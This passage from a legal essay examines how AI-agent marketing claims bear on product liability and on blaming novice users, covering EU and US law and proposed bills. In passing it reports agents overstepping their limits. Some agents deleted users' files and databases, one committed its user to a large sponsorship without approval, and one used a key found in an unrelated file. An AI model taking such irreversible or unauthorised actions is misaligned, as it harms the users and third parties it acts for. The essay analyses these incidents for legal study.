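The German industry federation BDI makes the opposite complaint. In an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), it says the reform shifts a balanced system against manufacturers, creates uncertainty and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. The concern about uncertainty is fair, since phrases like "excessive difficulties" have no settled meaning yet. The fear of abusive suits is less convincing for deleted files, because compensation is often small and excludes the most valuable data.

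### What each claim would do

The distinction between a promise and puffery is much less important under the directive than it was in the Golfing Gizmo case. A court has to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect a product to be, given its whole presentation, so a claim can count even if it isn't a promise and the user never read it.

Specific safety claims should have the most effect. If Anthropic tells customers that deleting anything needs their approval, the public may expect that, and an agent that deletes without asking would not meet that expectation. Vague headings such as "Secure by design" also add to the expectation of safety, though a judge would probably give them less weight.

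Marketing an agent as needing no supervision makes it foreseeable that users will leave it unsupervised, which affects whether the product is defective. It also makes those users less blameworthy under Article 13 for not watching it.

Claims that no skill is necessary help establish whom the product is for, and therefore how much checking the seller can expect of its users. They don't help a customer whose only complaint is that the app didn't work, because that complaint concerns fitness for purpose, not safety. Vague praise such as "Name the job and it's done" is probably the weakest evidence, although a whole page of it might suggest that the user can leave everything to the agent.

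A marketing claim, however bold, cannot bring an excluded loss within Article 6. This is a serious gap, because agent companies sell largely to people who want to start or run a business. Base44's terms forbid paid account holders to use the platform for personal purposes. If a customer breaks that rule and loses family records, the term shouldn't defeat a claim for compensation, because the exclusion depends on how people actually use their data and Article 15 bars contractual limits on liability. A florist who follows the rule and loses the shop's order book could have an excellent argument that the agent was defective and still have no claim under the directive.

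## Proposals from tort scholars and the US Congress

A florist in the United States whose agent erased the shop's order book would have much the same trouble as one in Europe. The economic loss rule and a liability cap would probably end the case before a jury saw the sales page. Several tort scholars and members of Congress want to change who pays when AI systems cause harm. Few of them discuss advertising at any length, but their arguments imply different answers on how much a claim like "no experience needed" should count. A court or legislature could choose among five rules:

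- The claim has no bearing on whether the agent is defective.
- The claim is evidence of what consumers expect, and a jury weighs it when judging the design.
- The claim is a promise, and the seller pays if it proves false.
- A seller that made the claim can't blame a novice for failing to supervise.
- The seller is strictly liable for the harm its agent causes, whatever it claimed.

US courts already use some of these approaches together. In *Hauter*, the court enforced a golf toy's label as a promise, and in *Benavides*, the jury heard Tesla's advertising as evidence of expectations. However, any wider liability might lead companies to stop serving beginners or advertise in vaguer words, and users might lose their reason to be careful.

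### What it takes to deter a claim

In a hypothetical example, 60% of an agent's users check its work before it does anything irreversible. Those who check can expect to lose $2 a year in damaged or deleted files, and those who don't, $20. The average loss is 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $20 = $9.20. The seller then starts advertising that nobody needs to watch the agent, and the share of users who check falls to 20%. The average loss rises by $7.20, to 0.2 × $2 + 0.8 × $20 = $16.40.

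If the claim brings in an extra $5 of profit per user, a seller that has to pay the whole $7.20 of extra loss loses $2.20 per user and will drop the claim. If a jury assigns the seller a third of the blame, as the Florida jury did with Tesla, the seller pays $2.40, keeps $2.60 and continues to make the claim. The claim becomes unprofitable only when the seller bears more than about 70% of the extra loss ($5 ÷ $7.20).

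Another option besides dropping the slogan is to add a recycle bin. Suppose this costs the seller $3 per user and cuts the expected loss to $2 for every user, whether or not they check. The table shows what the seller gains or loses per user each year.

| What the seller has to pay for (invented figures) | No claim, no bin | Claim, no bin | Claim and bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | +$5.00 | +$2.00 |
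| A third of the extra loss | $0 | +$2.60 | +$2.00 |
| All of the extra loss | $0 | −$2.20 | +$2.00 |
| All losses, claim or no claim | −$9.20 | −$11.40 | $0 |

A seller that has to pay for the whole extra loss does best by keeping the slogan and building the bin, which makes the slogan closer to true. If the seller has to pay only a third of that loss, the bin isn't worth building.

Real companies would pay less than $7.20, because many users never seek compensation. If one user in ten did, that amount would fall to 72 cents. The drop from 60% to 20% in the share of users who check is also much larger than any effect found in experiments, and nobody has measured the effect for agents. If the marketing claim cut that share only to 50%, the average loss would be $11, and the seller could pay the whole extra $1.80 and still profit.

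A user who stops checking adds $18 a year to their expected loss. If a year of checking takes more than $18 worth of their time, they are better off not checking, and "you don't need to watch it" is good advice.

### Ignoring the claim

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the legal costs of product liability may exceed its benefits for widely sold products. Companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators set safety standards. The paper is not about marketing slogans, but anyone who accepts its argument has little reason to extend liability because of one. By inference, it supports ignoring advertising when deciding whether a product is defective. Users could still sue over false statements, and the FTC could still act against misleading ones.

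The coding-agent incidents give this view some support. Replit and Railway both fixed their products quickly without a lawsuit. But Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane could publicize their losses in a way that a florist probably couldn't. Publicity also doesn't seem to have been enough at Google, if the later report of a wiped C drive was accurate. No US regulator sets a standard for how an agent deletes files, so the half of Polinsky and Shavell's argument that relies on regulation doesn't apply.

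Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the market a smaller role. In one of his examples, a client replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. If the client understands the tool's limits, leaving the loss with the client works quite well, because the client then takes care and picks the better tool, and developers have to compete on quality. But a developer can't fully explain the risks to a buyer if it can't fully predict its own system, so Herbosch thinks strict liability probably suits highly complex applications such as self-driving cars.

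Ignoring the marketing claim keeps beginners in the market, gives sellers no reason to write vaguely and leaves users with every reason to be careful. Its weakness is that the seller's advertising may have made users less careful. In the example, the seller keeps the whole $5 and users bear the whole $7.20.

### Expectations and promises

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules of tort and contract last longer than rules written for one machine. He uses early elevator laws as a warning. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. For AI products, he would leave manufacturers responsible for defects and users responsible for careless use, with juries deciding what was reasonable. He doesn't discuss effortlessness claims, but by inference a slogan would need no rule of its own, because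 courts could treat it as a warranty if it was specific and as evidence of expectations if it wasn't.

Those two treatments affect a seller's wording differently. Suppose the seller replaces its specific claim with a vague one, such as "it handles the rest", which earns only $3 per user and cuts the share of users who check to 40%. The average loss is then $12.80, or $3.60 above the starting point. If courts enforce only promises and call this slogan puffery, the seller pays nothing and keeps the $3, which is more than the $2 it would make from the specific claim and a bin. The seller therefore does better with the vague claim, which leaves users with less information and no bin.

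If courts count the vague slogan as evidence of what consumers expect and make the seller pay the whole $3.60, the seller loses 60 cents per user by using the slogan and goes back to the specific claim with the bin. Treating the slogan as evidence of expectations is therefore the better answer to the worry about vague wording.

It is also harder to predict. A jury has no scale for how far a sales page raises expectations, which is a version of Henderson and Twerski's complaint about vagueness. A company worried about liability might delete accurate statements along with its boasts. Herbosch points out that developers can shape what consumers expect through information and warnings. Boasts presumably shape expectations too, though he doesn't make that argument.

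In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi argued that courts should judge software developers as they judge doctors and other professionals, against the practice of their field, because even careful work produces errors. A natural extension, though not one Choi makes, is that a seller that compares its product to a team of engineers has promised an engineer's care. The seller would be promising ordinary precautions, such as copying a database before changing it, but not perfect results, just as a doctor doesn't promise a cure. A phrase that courts now dismiss as puffery would then have a fairly definite meaning. The user would still need an expert to say what a competent engineer does, which is expensive when the loss is a few hundred dollars.

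Choi's earlier *Crashworthy Code* (2019) applies even more directly to the recycle bin. Carmakers can't prevent every crash, but courts expect them to design cars that protect people when one happens. Choi proposed treating software failures the same way.

### Blaming the novice

In the example, the slogan stays profitable only because of the one-third share. If the seller couldn't blame a novice for not supervising, it would bear the full $7.20, unless the user had done something else wrong.

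Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) gives a reason for such a rule. Selbst argued that negligence law works badly when people rely on a tool whose errors they can't foresee, and that people are poor at staying alert while a machine does routine work. The article was mainly about professionals whose tools injure someone else, and Selbst worried that victims would go uncompensated because the professional hadn't been careless. Applying the argument to beginners who lose their own files is an inference, but if a trained doctor isn't careless for missing an error that nobody could foresee, a beginner isn't either.

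Herbosch comes closer to stating the rule. He expects users to take more care the more expertise they have and the more information the developer has given them. By that logic, a seller that tells people there is nothing to learn has given them little information and can't expect much care from them, although Herbosch doesn't apply the point to marketing. He would also relax the standard slightly for people who oversee repetitive tasks, because frequent warnings wear down their attention. He thinks it would be a mistake to reward developers for designs that "emphasize deployer negligence rather than minimize the potential for harm" (a deployer is whoever puts the system to use). An approval button that mainly records the user's consent is one such design.

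*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for agents and discusses a case the New York Times reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he finally paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

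Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who sets the goal and leaves the methods to the contractor generally isn't liable for those methods. Heyneman had set only the goal, so the loss should fall on the developer, or on whoever supplied the tool, if the tool could commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

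Anthropic's slogan for Cowork, "Say what, not how", describes almost the same arrangement. Yao doesn't discuss slogans, but a customer who takes this one literally has set a goal and left the methods to the software. The comparison is limited because the contractor rule mostly determines who pays an outsider, whereas the user in the lost-lease example wants compensation for their own loss.

Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, involve significant money or affect other people. The agent would also have to show how certain it is of its recommendations and periodically check that it was still pursuing the user's goal. The company would have to keep tamper-evident logs, and a court could hold missing logs against it. A seller that presented a wrong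 recommendation with false certainty could be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

Yao would let a user's choice to switch off approvals raise that user's share of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. The photographer's choice of Turbo mode would count for little on this test, because the setup had told him so little about the risk. A programmer who read a clear warning and switched the prompts off anyway would bear more of the blame. This makes the bar on blaming novices less absolute, which seems right, because a seller shouldn't lose its defence against someone who understood the risk.

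According to Yao, a California law, AB 316, already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that it acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the user and the seller.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has argued that products liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Her principle would assign some precautions to the seller and others to users. Whether or not it advertises, a seller can add a recycle bin with far less effort than a million users would need to learn to read delete commands. But even a novice can back up a folder to another drive in a few minutes. This suggests that claims of effortlessness should matter most for precautions that users could have taken but that the seller told them they could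 skip, most obviously watching the agent.

That division also addresses most of the worry that users will stop taking care. A court could reject the defense that a novice failed to supervise the agent, yet still reduce the award because the user kept no backup or gave the agent access to a whole drive. Users also have reason to be careful because no court will award much for the sentimental value of family photographs.

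The risk to beginners is more serious. A seller could keep its defence by declaring that its agent is for programmers only, and some would. Beginners would then lose a product that does get them working results. But the seller would lose their subscriptions, which gives it a reason not to exclude them. The $5 in the example roughly illustrates that incentive.

If only the words "no supervision needed" triggered the rule, a seller could avoid it by implying the same thing with a picture of a sleeping customer, so a court would have to look at the whole sales page. It also seems fair to apply the rule most strongly to users who saw that page, because the rule is meant to stop sellers from blaming people for following the sellers' own advice.

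### Strict liability whatever the seller claimed

Herbosch thinks existing tort law needs refinement rather than replacement, but he would make developers strictly liable for all the harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. One is harm that results from a user's informed and voluntary decision. The other applies when a system, such as a car that prevents accidents, brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. In that case, he suggests that an insurance scheme or public subsidies cover part of the harm. An agent that sorts one person's receipts helps few outsiders, so its seller could hardly use the second exception.

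He suggests two ways to reach that result without new legislation. One is for courts to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, the only kind of defect for which US law still imposes liability regardless of care. The category would then apply to software, even though every copy is the same. But a user would have to show that bad data, and not the ordinary unreliability of a language model, led the agent to mistake a signed lease for a duplicate. Herbosch accepts that even a well-trained system sometimes errs.

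He also suggests applying the alternative-design test more strictly and letting the alternative be no AI at all where a person could do the job. The drafters of the Restatement Third wanted to keep juries from making that comparison. Allowing it could also hurt beginners. If a court decided that they should have hired a developer, the remedy would take away a product that many of them bought because they couldn't afford a developer.

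Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, support strict liability for a different reason. They argue that when a person and an agent work together over many steps, nobody can reliably say which of them contributed what. They therefore think courts should stop trying in such cases and rely on strict liability for whole enterprises or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. This is persuasive for a long writing project but less so for a deleted drive, where the log shows the command and whether anyone approved it.

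The same two scholars, Mukherjee and Chang, take a more conventional route in *Operational Agency* (2026). It proposes that courts examine how an agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these features as evidence of the fault of the people behind it. A diagram of causes would help divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. Because all three features belong to the software, a court using this method would also have to consider the sales page, or it would miss one reason the user wasn't watching the agent.

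Strict liability removes the incentive for vague wording, because the seller pays the same whatever it writes. Its effect on beginners depends on price. In the example, a seller that made the claim, built no bin and paid for every loss would need another $16.40 a year from each user. That is about 7% of a $240 subscription, which few customers would notice. A free user would cost the seller the same $16.40 and bring in no revenue, so sellers would probably drop free plans first. Real losses also vary much more than an average suggests, and without insurance a small company might not survive a loss like PocketOS's.

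Full compensation could make users much less careful. If everybody stopped checking, the average loss would rise from $9.20 to $20 even without any advertising. With the bin, it would stay at $2 whatever users did, so the objection is strong only for agents without safeguards. Herbosch would keep comparative fault in any case, and advertising would matter there too, because a jury would have to decide how much care to expect from someone the seller had told to relax.

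Strict liability in tort still wouldn't help the florist as long as it excludes purely financial loss, which Herbosch lists among the failings of current law. US judges created this exclusion, known as the economic loss rule, and Congress or a state legislature could change it by statute.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites chatbots that contributed to the deaths of several teenagers. The senators evidently had cases like Sewell Setzer's in mind more than software agents that delete folders.

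The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would end the dispute over whether software is a product or a service, at least for claims under the act. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker's summary, lists four things a claimant could prove against a developer:

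- It failed to take reasonable care in the design.
- It failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- It broke an express warranty.
- It sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

The design ground uses a negligence standard, and the sales page would be useful evidence of which users the company should have designed for. The warranty ground makes specific claims enforceable under federal law, so a seller that advertised that its agent asks for approval before every deletion would be liable if the agent deleted something without asking.

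The last ground imposes strict liability, but it keeps the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which the *Barker* court feared jurors would read too narrowly. A federal jury could decide that a program that loses files isn't dangerous enough to create liability.

None of the four grounds deals with blaming a novice. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, another tracker's summary, liability would pass to a deployer, roughly a business that uses someone else's system, if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Leaving an agent to run overnight, as its seller suggested, is neither. Two very similar Illinois bills make the connection to advertising clearer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the product "contrary to the express warranty". The seller's own statements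 would then help define misuse, and a seller that promised its agent could run unattended would find it hard to call an unattended run misuse. That bill went to a subcommittee in February 2026. The other, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), dates from the same month.

The federal bill would also restrict unconscionable waivers of liability, meaning terms too one-sided to enforce fairly. This could matter more to users of agents than any of the four grounds, since a cap can limit recovery to $120 even when a claim otherwise succeeds. But judges can already refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, and they rarely object to caps on commercial loss. A consumer who lost ten years of photographs might escape a cap that would bind the florist. The European approach, which voids every limit on the manufacturer's liability to the injured person,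 is simpler and leaves less to argue about.

Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* also lists class actions. Class actions and government suits are important when each loss is small. In the example, a seller that faced a claim from one user in ten had little reason to change, but a state attorney general could sue over the practice as a whole.

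Claimants would have four years to sue, and the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg warn that this raises questions of due process and fairness. A company that set its prices in 2025 under one set of rules could fairly object to paying under another. That objection is weaker if the company broke an express promise, because state law already made it liable for that.

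Dickinson's argument would count against the bill, because he opposes statutes for particular technologies and expects large companies to shape them. But the four grounds come almost word for word from ordinary products liability, so they shouldn't go out of date as the elevator laws did.

The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracker. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so a new version would need another sponsor alongside Hawley.

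### Bills on rogue agents and state law

Lawmakers have introduced narrower bills since the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). At a Senate hearing the day before, Hawley called for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). PocketOS might try to use such a law because its agent used a key it had found in an unrelated file, but "hacking" is an awkward description of what the agent did while working for PocketOS.

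Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed a week later with the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would most help outsiders such as PocketOS's car rental customers, because a user who approved a deletion is not a third party.

A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September could affect ordinary users more, and to their disadvantage. It would give AI companies a duty to design safe products and give the federal courts a role (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also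 let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A duty that the commerce secretary enforces against catastrophic risks does not help someone who has lost a lease. The override might take away a remedy, depending on what counts as a state AI law. The Illinois bills, if they passed, would be obvious candidates for override. Ordinary tort law might also be overridden, even though it isn't about AI, because the US Supreme Court has read similar language broadly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The court held that the statute also blocked a patient's tort suit over a balloon catheter that had burst during surgery, because a jury's verdict would impose a requirement too. Congress can avoid that result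 by expressly preserving state tort claims.

The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Californians could probably still rely on *Hauter* and *Barker*. Under a broad override with no such exception, they could lose those precedents without gaining a federal claim. There have been no reports since September that the Senate negotiators have settled how far their override would reach.
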